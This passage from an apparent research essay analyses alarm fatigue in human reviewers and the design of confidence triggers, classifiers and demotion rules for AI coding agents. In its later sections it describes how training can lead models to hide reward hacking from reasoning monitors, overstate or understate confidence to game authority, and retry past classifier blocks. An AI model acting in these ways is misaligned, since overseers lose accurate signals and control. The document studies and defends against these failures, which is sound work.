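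Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, measured workload among 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York, whose software had shown them more than 1.2 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations. For each additional reminder per visit, a clinician's acceptance rate was 30% lower. For each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient, the rate was 10% lower. The number of patients or visits made no clear difference, and acceptance of six newly introduced reminders didn't decline over time.

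These results suggest that clinicians were reacting to the number and usefulness of the reminders, not simply getting tired or becoming used to them. But the study compared clinicians with one another, so low acceptance could also have caused repeated reminders, since a reminder that a doctor ignores may come up again at the next visit.

### Why a high override rate doesn't prove fatigue

Hospital software also warns doctors when a prescription might be dangerous, and doctors override most of these warnings. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies with override rates between 46% and 96%. Reviewers judged between 29% and 100% of the overrides appropriate, depending on the study. A doctor might override a warning against combining two drugs, for example, because the patient had already taken them together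 without trouble.

An override rate is hard to interpret without knowing the alarm precision, which is the share of alarms that precede a failure. In the earlier worked example, that share would be 13.9%, so a reviewer who never made a mistake would override 86% of alarms.

Approval rates for AI agents are also hard to interpret. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and takes this as a sign that many click through by reflex. But most of the commands are harmless, so careful users might approve nearly as many. Users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests. This difference doesn't establish that they approve individual requests by reflex, since people can reject a plan simply because they prefer another approach.

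Interviews in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) provide more direct evidence. Software practitioners described becoming less careful over time, clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. Refusing a request can also create more work, because the agent then looks for another route and may ask again. Some users turn off the prompts altogether, and a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed.

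Fewer approvals don't always mean less supervision, though. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data in which experienced Claude Code users turned on automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often.

### Whether harm follows

To show that alarm fatigue causes harm, researchers would have to establish both that a missed alarm led to an injury and that earlier alarms caused the miss. Five of the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed examined harm from drugs, and all five linked inappropriate overrides to more harm. But that link doesn't establish that earlier alarms caused the overrides, because a doctor can wrongly override a warning for many reasons, including misjudgment.

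Drew and colleagues describe a patient who died in 2010 after several low-heart-rate alarms that nobody working on the unit remembered hearing. Federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed. Silencing alarms, rather than ignoring them, can also be dangerous. Ruskin, Rice and Corvin (2020), in *ATC Signaling Systems*, cite the Deepwater Horizon oil rig disaster, before which a gas alarm had been disabled for a year so that false alarms wouldn't disturb the crew at night.

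Such cases don't show how often harm occurs. *Alarm Fatigue and Missed Nursing Care*, a survey of nurses in neonatal and paediatric intensive care, found only weak correlations between alarm fatigue and the reasons nurses gave for missed care.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of incidents involving AI agents. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking for approval, and some users did so to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. Incident reports can't show how much risk this adds, because they leave out the sessions in which automatic approval did no harm.

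### Air traffic controllers who kept responding

The main contrary evidence comes from air traffic controllers. Their software raises a conflict alert when two aircraft may come too close together. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined radar data around 497 alerts at five facilities and found that 47% were false. Facilities with more false alerts didn't have more missed or delayed responses to true ones, and their aircraft didn't come too close together more often. Controllers often acted before the alert appeared.

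A comparison of five facilities could easily miss a modest effect. The alerts were also right about half the time, which is much better than most hospital alarms or the agent monitors described earlier. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* describes a West African airspace where 313 of 315 conflict alerts were false. Wickens and colleagues' findings may therefore not apply to alarms that are almost always wrong.

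*Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* found that controllers didn't respond to most alerts, but many of the alerts were very brief. As with overrides in hospitals, the lack of a response doesn't prove that anyone was inattentive.

Ruskin and colleagues attribute the controllers' performance to professionalism and constant engagement with the task. Another likely reason is that controllers can check an alert against the radar screen they are already watching. The nurses whom Bonafide and colleagues filmed usually got a text message with the room number and the word "monitor", so they had to go and look to find out whether the alarm mattered.

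Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, tested how being able to check an alarm affects people's responses to it. In four laboratory experiments, 256 people used an alarm in a simulated quality-control task while also doing other work. The alarm's precision ranged from 10% to 90%. When participants couldn't check the alarm and its precision was 50% or less, most ignored many alarms. When they could check it against the underlying data, they ignored far fewer, even if checking took more effort. The results also depended on how much other work they had.

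People who can't check whether alarms are true often respond to about the share they believe are true. Psychologists call this probability matching, and it works badly when all the alarms look alike. In the worked example, 13.9% of alarms are true, which is above the 7% demotion threshold, so the reviewer should act on every alarm. A reviewer who instead acts on a random 14% of alarms will catch only 14% of the failures the detector finds, which reduces the whole system's detection rate from 80% to 11%.

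The check also has to be able to reveal the fault. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent. They were confident but missed defects that produced no visible error. They had run generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would have exposed the defects.

### Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers

In August 2026, Anthropic published the largest experiment on human approval of an AI agent's actions. Through a research vendor, the company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of its original text. The dangerous command did not run, even if the tester approved it.

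The testers caught 143 of the commands (13.6%), while the auto mode classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and that the testers refused 6 that the classifier allowed. The other figures in the table are calculated from these.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
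| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers caught about 15% of the commands the classifier blocked, but only 5% of those it missed. If their errors had been independent of the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116 missed commands instead of 6. Having a tester check every command the classifier allowed would have raised detection only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

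Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. This fits alarm fatigue, but Anthropic doesn't say whether the dangerous prompt's position was random. If it wasn't, the later dangerous prompts may have gone mostly to testers who clicked quickly from the start. Fatigue also can't explain most of the misses, since testers missed about 83% of dangerous commands even early in a session.

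Anthropic sells the product that did better in this comparison. The testers worked in an artificial environment with none of their own code or data at risk, so they had less reason to be careful than a developer on a real project. Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers refused, so the experiment compares detection rates but not false alarm rates.

Data from real sessions are consistent with this. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

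If reviewers really do miss this much, the demotion threshold has to rise. When a reviewer catches a share r of dangerous commands and never refuses a good one, the chance that a flagged command still causes a failure is q = p(1 − r). Putting this into the earlier rule, p > q + c/L, gives

ask the reviewer if p > c/(rL)

With L = 100 and c = 2, as in the worked example, the threshold is about 12% for a reviewer who catches 17% of dangerous commands and 40% for one who catches 5%. Alarms with a precision of 13.9% would be worth sending to a tester early in a session, but not after 50 prompts, assuming c is the same for every review. This also matters when Claude Code returns to manual approval after repeated blocks, although a user who has just seen several blocks may read the next prompt more carefully.

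### Designing alarms for limited attention

An alarm budget limits how many alarms each reviewer receives in a given period. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated how it might help. In one simulation, the reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first 25 reviews, then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further review, down to a minimum of 20%. On a set of 125 mostly difficult actions, sending every action to this reviewer let 57% of the dangerous ones through. Sending only the riskiest 64% of actions let 42% of the dangerous ones through, even though some of them never reached the reviewer.

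A budget could also make it harder for an attacker to hide a malicious action among harmless ones. In Turan's simulation, when the monitor sent 88% of harmless actions for review, a malicious action surrounded by 50 harmless ones had a 40% chance of approval. When the monitor sent only 26%, the attack didn't start to work until there were about 100 harmless actions.

Turan's simulation involved no people, and its main result follows from the assumed fatigue curve. Anthropic's testers were also far less reliable at the start than Turan's simulated reviewer. An operator would therefore have to measure how its own reviewers perform rather than copy a figure such as 25 reviews. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends slowing the system down, pausing low-priority agents or adding reviewers if the load exceeds the budget.

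One simple way to decide which alarms use up the budget is to rank them by expected loss, so that a 2% chance of losing 1,000 comes before a 30% chance of losing 10. This depends on people agreeing about what is risky. When Turan had a language model label the 125 actions in three roles, the "cautious" reviewer called 45 of them safe and the "pragmatic" one called 87 safe. An organisation should therefore decide in advance which losses matter most. Neither Turan nor *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* tested ranking on human reviewers.

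Cutting alarms too far leads to more missed events. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences* (2007) explains that false alarms make people less likely to act when an alarm sounds, while missed events make them less willing to assume all is well when no alarm sounds. A reviewer who can't assume this has to watch the agent as well as answer its alarms.

Batching replaces several decisions with one. The results from Ancker and colleagues suggest starting with repeated requests, so that a reviewer doesn't have to judge the same command again when nothing relevant has changed. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes agents that ask for approval of a whole plan instead of each step. The 39% rejection rate for plans in Claude Code suggests that users engage with them, but it doesn't show whether they notice dangerous steps. The agent may also depart from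 the plan, and Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi warn in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that experienced developers sometimes treat a plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent will do. Approval of a plan shouldn't cover an irreversible step that the plan didn't mention.

A short delay before an alarm sounds can remove alarms that would have stopped by themselves. *Detecting False Alarms by Analyzing Alarm-Context Information* (Fernandes, Miles and Lucena, 2020) cites hospital studies in which delays reduced false alarms by 25% to 67%. In a Kenyan neonatal unit, 87% of 565,413 alarms lasted 30 seconds or less, according to *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds*. Delays could also suit a research agent whose confidence drops briefly while it switches to a better line of search. If the agent is about to delete something, the system has to hold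 the command during the delay.

Showing evidence with each alarm has the best experimental support, because Manzey and colleagues tested access to such evidence directly, though not with AI agents. Current prompts often leave this evidence out. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* gives the example of a request to run "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but can run any code in that file. A more useful prompt would show which files the command would change and whether the user could undo the changes. This information should come from a separate program where possible, since an agent's account of its own actions can be misleading.

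A prompt could also include the probability that the alarm is false. Fernandes and colleagues built such a label for hospital alarms but tested it only in a simulated intensive care unit, without nurses. The label could backfire if people ignored every alarm marked "86% likely to be false", even though in the worked example they should act on all of them.

Operators can check whether reviewers are still paying attention by planting test cases. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes that AI companies plant flaws in their agents' work and report the share that gets past both AI monitors and human reviewers. Anthropic's experiment shows that the method is practical for permission prompts, as long as approving a planted command does nothing. An operator needs a fair number of planted cases to estimate the detection rate precisely. If a reviewer catches 18 of 20, the 95% confidence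 interval for the true rate runs from 68% to 99%.

Planted cases might also keep reviewers alert. If 2 of every 100 alarms need action, adding 10 planted ones raises the share to 12 of 110, or about 11%, and reviewers who respond in proportion to that share would act more often. But each planted case uses some of the alarm budget, and reviewers may learn to recognise them. Mitchell and colleagues also propose rotating reviewers and adding deliberate pauses before approval, but they didn't test either measure. If a reviewer starts missing more of the planted cases, the operator should send that reviewer fewer alarms and hold irreversible actions until someone can check them properly.

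## When the monitored system learns to keep the trigger quiet

An uncertainty signal can become less reliable because it has consequences. Suppose an AI system loses authority whenever its stated confidence is low, and its developers keep training it to finish tasks. Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to repeat whatever came before a high reward. Runs that end early because of low confidence get little reward, so training favours outputs that sound confident, whether or not the task is going well. This can happen even if the model has no goal of keeping its authority and no information about the trigger.

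### What a small bonus does to an honest report

The Brier reward that Hathidara used to train stated confidence, 1 − (c − Y)², pays most for honesty. If the true chance of success is p, stating c earns on average

1 − p(1 − p) − (c − p)²

Only the last term depends on the report, and it is zero when c = p. Stating a threshold τ instead of a lower p therefore costs (τ − p)². Now suppose that the system keeps its authority only if it states at least τ, and that keeping it is worth an extra reward B. Overstating pays if

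B > (τ − p)², which for p below τ means p > τ − √B

With τ = 0.8 and B = 0.04, overstating raises the average score whenever the true probability is between 0.6 and 0.8. At p = 0.7, an honest report scores 0.79 on average, while a report of 0.8 scores 0.78 plus the bonus, or 0.82. The penalty grows with the square of the exaggeration, so small exaggerations lower the score very little, and cutting the bonus to a quarter (0.01) only halves the range, to between 0.7 and 0.8.

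If the true chances of success are spread evenly from 0 to 1, a system that reports honestly would keep control of 20% of cases and fail in 10% of those. With the bonus, it would keep control of 40% of cases and fail in 20% of those, which is four times as many failures. Recalibration can't undo this, because the system now reports the same confidence for a case with a 61% chance of success as for one with a 79% chance.

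A realistic bonus could be much bigger than 0.04. Hathidara's live training gave task success and calibration equal weight, though it never ended a run for low confidence. Suppose a trigger had ended every run with stated confidence below 0.8 and given no credit for success, while the calibration reward stayed the same. Keeping authority would then have been worth p, the true probability of success, and overstating confidence would have raised the expected reward whenever p was above about 0.28.

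*The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (2026) considers the general problem of a report that is rewarded twice, once for accuracy and once for what it authorises. Any approval rule that separates systems worth approving from the rest must depend on the report in a way that makes the most rewarding report differ from the true belief. But the shift is predictable, so the overseer can adjust the threshold to allow for it. In the example, a designer who wants the system to keep only cases with p of at least 0.8 should demand a stated confidence of 1.0, because the accuracy penalty for claiming 1.0 when p is lower would exceed the bonus. However, no report can exceed 1, so if B is larger than 0.04, some cases below 0.8 will pass any threshold the designer sets. The designer also has to know B, and few training set-ups make it explicit.

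Some extra rewards do less harm. One version of Hathidara's live training added 0.4c(1 − c) to the reward, where c is the agent's stated confidence, to stop c from collapsing to 0 or 1. If the true chance of success is p, the stated confidence that earns the most reward is (p + 0.2)/1.4. Only 5.7% of the untrained agent's steps belonged to successful runs, and at that rate the formula implies an overstatement of about 13 percentage points. The measured calibration error was 11.5 points. This distortion doesn't change how cases rank by confidence, so recalibration can remove it.

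### Signals that changed in training

A signal can decay even if no reward refers to it. Before training, the next-token entropy of Hathidara's model predicted success better than its stated confidence did in all three environments. Training on recorded runs then cut the average entropy about sixfold, so a trigger with a fixed entropy threshold would have almost stopped firing. Lowering the threshold wouldn't have fixed the trigger, because entropy's AUROC ended at 0.40 in the text adventures and 0.43 in the simulated shop. Entropy was, if anything, lower on steps from failing runs.

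The reward probably explains part of this. The model earned half a point for reproducing the recorded action, even if the recorded run had failed, so training could have made it certain of actions that led to failure. An operator could in principle treat low entropy as the warning instead, but would first need outcomes from the retrained model to discover that the signal had flipped.

Training pressure on the signal itself can do more damage. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for reward hacks (ways to score well without doing the task properly) was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. According to results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning over the run, while features of the solutions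 that suggest hacking became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run with the reasoning hidden from the grader, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions.

Given those figures, an alarm count can be badly misleading. If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, about 80 openly discussed (down from 89) and 46 silent (up from 11). A monitor that caught every openly discussed hack would have raised 10% fewer alarms while missing four times as many hacks. An operator who tracked only the hacking terms would have seen an even greater apparent improvement.

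Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, cite the accident as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning. The temptation to do so is understandable, because *CoT Monitoring*, an OpenAI paper from March 2025, found that including a reasoning monitor in the reward produced more capable and better-aligned agents when optimisation was low. A developer who stopped measuring at that stage could easily keep using a training method that later ruins the monitor.

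Distribution-shift detectors are open to the same kind of pressure, which *Deceptive Risk Minimization* (Majumdar, 2025) uses for a benign purpose. In one example, a person shows a robot how to do a task at tables of slightly different colours. A policy trained in the ordinary way fails when the colour changes a lot. Majumdar therefore adds a training penalty based on a conformal test martingale, the betting detector described earlier, which here monitors the robot's internal representation of the images. The penalty grows with the gambler's wealth, so training removes colour from the representation, and the detector does not fire when the table's colour changes.

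It is correct for the detector not to fire in this case, since the colour of the table has nothing to do with the task. But the penalty applies equally to features that matter, and the ordinary training loss preserves those only if they affected performance on the training data. If dim light had been harmless in every demonstration but spoiled the robot's grip in a darker room, training could remove brightness from the representation too, and the detector would miss the change. The same detector fires quickly on the raw images, which training can't alter. A designer who wants a shift trigger should therefore run it on the raw inputs, not on features that the monitored system has learned.

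All of these changes happened without an adversary. A deliberate adversary can sometimes evade several monitors at once, so adding a second monitor reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it.

### Demotions that nobody needed

The system can also have an incentive to understate its confidence. If a demotion brings an extra reward D, a system whose chance of success p is above τ gains by stating slightly less than τ whenever D exceeds (p − τ)². With τ = 0.8 and D = 0.04, this holds for every p from 0.8 to just under 1, so the system would hand over nearly all the tasks it does best.

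Ordinary training choices could create such a bonus. A developer might penalize a model for its own tokens but not for the reviewer's time, or give it full credit when a stronger model finishes the job. The developer can remove the bonus by scoring a success as 1, a failure as 0 and a handover as 1 − q − c/L, where q is the fallback's failure rate, c the cost of switching and L the loss from a failure. The system then does best by handing over exactly when its chance of failure exceeds q + c/L, which is the demotion threshold. In the earlier worked example, a handover would earn 0.93. If the reviewers become overloaded and q rises, the reward for a handover has to fall, or the system will keep sending them cases they no longer handle better than it does.

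Work avoidance and caution look similar in a log, since both appear as a low score followed by a handover. The operator has to let some flagged tasks continue, where a mistake would do little harm, to tell the two apart. If the system gave those tasks a 70% chance of success and 95% of them succeed, it is understating its ability, whatever the reason. The operator cannot run this test on actions too dangerous to try, which are also the ones where a needless demotion is easiest to excuse.

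An outsider may also want the agent demoted, since anyone who can deliberately cause false alarms can take it out of service. Three in a row would be enough to end an unattended Claude Code session.

Some of Anthropic's other choices reduce that risk. A separate probe scans files and web pages for planted instructions. When it finds something suspicious, it adds a warning to what the agent reads and lets the session continue. When a helper agent returns from a subtask with a suspicious history, the main agent still gets its results, with a security warning. An outsider therefore can't end the session or destroy the work with one suspicious passage, but the protection now depends on the agent heeding the warning.

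An alarm that an outsider provokes may still correctly indicate an attack. The better response is often to block the source, such as a website or a sender, without reducing the agent's authority over unrelated work. This requires a signal that identifies which input caused the alarm, which a single confidence score for the whole session can't do.

### Keeping the signal out of training

If no reward depends on the signal, training does not directly push the model to distort it. Developers have found it hard to keep rewards separate from the signal. *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, covers an accident at OpenAI in which the models that graded training runs could read the chain of thought (CoT), or written reasoning, of the model in training. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored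 1.5% of the runs. According to the review, Anthropic made a similar mistake in 8% of the reinforcement learning (RL) episodes for Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

OpenAI found the problem when it built a system to detect this kind of exposure and scanned its past training runs. Its staff then looked for damage and found that access to the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the rewards, and that a general score of how well monitors could read the model stayed fairly constant. Redwood's reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI that a large effect was unlikely, and estimated that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the accident had caused.

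The remaining concern is rare events. Suppose the model mentioned a goal of gaining power in one affected run in a thousand, and the grader marked down only those runs. Training could teach the model to stop mentioning the goal without changing the average score. The reviewer estimated a chance of about 3% that the accident had suppressed something of this kind. Even an effect on 1% of the affected runs could cover 1.5 billion tokens, by the review's rough estimate, which is more reinforcement learning than in almost any published study of how fast monitorability degrades.

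A trigger for rare, serious failures depends on the kind of evidence that accidentally training against a model's written reasoning could erase. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* warns that later models could partly inherit obscured reasoning if developers use the affected models to start their training. It also notes that Anthropic relied little on written reasoning in its risk assessment, and it doesn't treat the incidents as typical of the company's safety work.

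Even perfect separation would leave indirect effects. Researchers have observed that rewards for a model's outputs can change its reasoning too, and Hathidara's entropy signal decayed without any reward for low entropy. Selection can also quiet the trigger. A company that releases whichever of two model versions has fewer handovers may be choosing the more overconfident one, even if neither was ever rewarded for avoiding the trigger.

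### Scoring confidence apart from authority

Stated confidence usually needs some training to be useful. A developer can reward accuracy in a setting where the stated confidence has no effect on the run, which makes the bonus B zero. Hathidara's live training worked this way, since every run continued whatever confidence the agent stated. Calibration improved and task success stayed about the same. A developer can also remove the bonus by having a separate estimator produce the confidence score, provided the estimator has no share in the reward for finishing tasks.

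The separation is easy to lose after release. If the developer later trains on records from real use, the trigger will have cut short the runs in which the model reported low confidence. Those runs earned less, so training would again reward the model for reporting high confidence. A calibration reward couldn't correct this, because a person or another model finished the work and there is no record of how the model would have done. The developer could leave those runs out, but the model would then get no practice at recognising the cases the trigger is meant to catch.

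If a separate estimator reads the agent's explanations, the agent's training can still affect the estimator's score by making those explanations more persuasive.

### Judging actions instead of explanations

Claude Code's classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's text or the results of earlier commands. Anthropic removed the agent's text so that the agent couldn't persuade the classifier to make a bad decision, for example by claiming that the user had already approved a step. The classifier also judges what a command would do, not only how it looks, so if the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier examines the script's contents.

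The classifier did worse on real cases of agents overstepping their users' wishes when Anthropic also gave it the agent's messages and the command results. A version given only the commands missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked actions that users had clearly asked for, because it had no record of their requests.

The classifier still misses 17% of those real cases. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but treated something the user had said as consent. A request to "clean up the PR", for instance, doesn't give permission to overwrite the history of a shared branch. The classifier also can't check where a detail came from, so if an agent cancels a job the user never named, it can't tell whether the agent looked up the job's identifier or made it up.

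A blocked agent can also try again. If each attempt at a dangerous action had an independent 17% chance of passing, the chance of at least one success in three attempts would be 43%. This isn't an estimate of the real rate, because Anthropic tells the agent to look for a safer path and not to work around the block, and misses on similar commands probably aren't independent. But repeated attempts can raise the chance that one passes, so a limit on consecutive blocks is useful even when the classifier catches most individual commands. If a developer trained the agent with this classifier in the loop and rewarded runs without blocks, the training would favor commands that look harmless.

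Ignoring the reasoning also discards evidence. *CoT Monitoring* found that reading an agent's reasoning can be far more effective at catching reward hacks than watching only its actions and outputs, and that GPT-4o could monitor o3-mini, a stronger model. Anthropic describes action monitors and reasoning monitors as complementary. An action monitor can catch a harmful command from a model that hides its reasons, and a reasoning monitor can catch a harmful plan whose individual steps look innocent.

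Neither source of evidence is secure. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro can control the content of its written reasoning better than any other current model, and that nobody knew this at its release because the benchmark for it didn't exist. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that, in the UK AI Security Institute's tests of new models, many of the properties that make agents monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. A detection rate measured on last year's model may therefore be too high for this year's, even with the same monitor.

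### Checking alarms against later outcomes

The best evidence that a signal has decayed comes from the failures themselves, since alarm counts reveal almost nothing. The earlier detector catches 80% of failures and has a 5% false alarm rate. In 10,000 cases, of which 1% fail, it raises about 575 alarms, 80 of them correct. If training halves its detection rate, it still raises about 535. Alarms fall by 7%, which is well within ordinary variation, but missed failures triple from 20 to 60. An operator would notice only by checking, for each failure, whether the trigger had fired.

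Outcome checks work best when the system can't influence the outcome measure. In Hathidara's games, the environment determines whether a task succeeded. A coding agent's automated tests are less secure, because the agent can write code that passes them without solving the problem, which is a standard form of reward hacking. An agent that has learned to do this will appear confident and successful, so its confidence will look well calibrated. User reports and reviews by people who weren't involved in the task are harder to game, but they arrive later and miss failures that nobody notices.

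The checks also come too late to prevent the first failure after a signal has decayed. With only a few serious failures a year, an operator might need several years to tell a detection rate of 80% from one of 40%. For actions that can't be undone, it is safer to treat every retrained model's signal as untested and require approval regardless of the model's confidence.

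## Sizing the demotion, restoring authority and testing the trigger

A weak or untested signal can still be useful if the response to it is mild. An extra check takes a few seconds and can be worth running on very little evidence. Taking away an agent's permission to deploy code for a month needs much more evidence. Designers can therefore rank demotions by severity and require more evidence for the more severe ones.

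In this invented example, one action in 2,000 would cause a failure with a loss of 100. The earlier rule for an imperfect reviewer, p > c/(rL), applies to every response here, where r is the share of failures the response prevents. The last column shows the minimum likelihood ratio the alarm needs for p to reach that threshold.

| Response | Cost of each use | Share of failures it prevents | Threshold for p | Likelihood ratio needed |
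|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run an extra check | 0.2 | 80% | 0.25% | 5 |
| Block one action | 1 | 100% | 1% | 20 |
| Require approval for a while | 5 | 50% | 10% | 220 |
| Stop the session | 20 | 100% | 20% | 500 |
| Withdraw a permission until further notice | 60 | 100% | 60% | 3,000 |

The longer demotions may need less evidence than this, because they can also prevent later failures. They do so only if the alarm reflects a lasting problem, such as a faulty update, rather than a single misread request.

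The order of the rungs depends on how many dangerous actions reviewers catch. If they caught only 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did, it would take a likelihood ratio of about 1,160 to justify requiring approval. Stopping the session would then require less evidence than asking a person.

### A trial run as the extra check

An extra check is often more informative when it shows what an action does than when it gives a second opinion on the same text. The command "make clean", for example, removes temporary files in one project and could delete the source code in another, depending on a file that the command calls. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called Caper that saves a snapshot of the agent's workspace, runs the proposed command there with the network switched off, and gives a separate model a short report of the effects. If the model approves, Caper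 keeps the results. Otherwise, it restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

Wu and colleagues tested this on 102 tasks in which a tool the user asked the agent to run also destroyed a protected file. Each task had a safe twin with the same request and command but a harmless tool. When the approving model saw only the conversation, it blocked 61.8% of the safe twins. When it also saw the trial run's report of effects, it blocked the harmful command in 84.3% of the dangerous tasks and blocked one of the 102 safe twins. Asking the model to predict the effects didn't reduce the false blocks at all. The trial run added about half a second to each command that the model allowed.

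The decision has to come before a command's changes take effect. In a rival system, the agent could see what its command had changed and undo it. It did so in 66 of the 102 dangerous runs, but 35.3% of all runs still ended in harm, compared with 7.8% under Caper.

A snapshot can't recall an email or restore a record on someone else's server, so a trial run suits local commands best. A malicious tool might also behave well when it detects a sandbox. Wu and colleagues didn't test their sandbox against an attacker who knew about it.

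### How Claude Code climbs the ladder

Claude Code's auto mode uses several of these rungs. According to Anthropic, the fast first stage of its classifier flags 8.5% of harmless actions and misses 6.6% of real cases of an agent overstepping its user's wishes, a likelihood ratio of about 11. In the invented example, that justifies another check but not a block. The slower second stage lowers false alarms to 0.4% but raises misses to 17%, for a ratio of about 200, which is enough to justify a block. If the block is wrong, the agent usually has to retry only once.

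The 17% comes from nine misses in 52 cases, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 30%. This uncertainty barely affects the decision to block, because the ratio stays between about 175 and 230 across that range. It matters much more for estimating how many dangerous actions will get through, since that number could vary by a factor of three.

A ratio of 200 is slightly too low to justify a period of manual approval in the example. Claude Code waits for three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, which gives more evidence unless the classifier is repeating the same mistake. The count of 20 is less reliable in long sessions, where it works partly as a time limit. At a false alarm rate of 0.4%, an agent would reach it after 5,000 harmless actions on average.

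OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, uses a moving window instead. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, a separate reviewer agent interrupts the work after three denials in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews. Old false alarms drop out of the window, so the rule responds to the current rate of denials.

Codex also relies more on fixed limits. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative breakdown of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. The sandbox contained 9,280, and the other 720 went to the reviewer, which denied seven. The agent found a safer route after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three. The reviewer denied 90.3% of synthetic cases of overreach.

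### Whether manual approval is a stronger fallback

After repeated blocks, Claude Code hands the decision from a classifier to a person. In Anthropic's experiment, the classifier caught 89% of the dangerous commands, while human testers caught 13.6% of the same commands. On those figures, the fallback is much weaker than what it replaces. Anthropic calls auto mode "arguably a regression" only for people who review every action carefully.

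The user does know better than any monitor what they agreed to, and most of the classifier's misses that Anthropic examined were mistakes about that. According to Anthropic's current documentation, repeated blocks usually mean the classifier lacks information about the user's infrastructure, and the user can often correct such false alarms quickly. The fallback therefore probably works well for letting harmless work continue but does little to stop dangerous work.

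According to the same documentation, the demotion is very short, because approving the prompted action resumes auto mode. If the action is dangerous and the user is as attentive as the testers were early in their sessions, there is about an 83% chance that one click will both run the action and return the agent to auto mode. Codex is stricter. A user can approve one retry of one exact action, and the reviewer checks the action again and may still refuse it.

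Unattended Claude Code sessions used to end when they reached this limit, but the current version refuses the action and lets the agent continue. An outsider can no longer end a session by provoking three blocks, but the limit also no longer stops an agent that keeps trying.

A stronger design would keep the classifier running during manual approval and require approval from both the classifier and the user before an irreversible action. The user could override the classifier for reversible actions.

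The classifier's advantage over people also depends on the cases. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested an early version of auto mode on 128 requests that deliberately left the target or the acceptable risk unclear. It missed 81.0% of the actions that went too far (95% confidence interval 73.8% to 87.4%). More than a third of the 253 actions were edits to project files, which never reach the classifier. Among the 160 actions it did review, the classifier missed 70.3% of those that went too far and blocked 31.9% of those that didn't. A block therefore had a likelihood ratio of 0.93, so it was no evidence of overreach on these requests.

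Auto mode also performed poorly on Wu and colleagues' hidden-tool tasks, with harm in 62.7% of runs, compared with 71.6% when nothing checked the commands. They ran its classifier on an OpenAI model, so it might do better on Anthropic's own. But with the same agent and the same OpenAI model, replacing the built-in check with a trial run reduced harm to 6.9% of runs.

### Giving authority back

Any demotion that lasts longer than one action needs a rule for ending it. If the same threshold is used for demotion and restoration, a signal that hovers near it will make the system switch back and forth. With a threshold of 7%, an estimated chance of failure that drifts between 6% and 8% could cause a handover every few minutes, and each handover has its own risks. The designer can prevent this by using separate thresholds, for example demoting the system above 7% and restoring it below 3%.

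A minimum waiting time also limits switching. If every demotion lasts at least half an hour, the system can lose its authority at most about twice an hour, however noisy the signal is. But waiting isn't evidence that the fault is gone. An agent that misunderstood a database's structure will still misunderstand it 30 minutes later unless something has changed.

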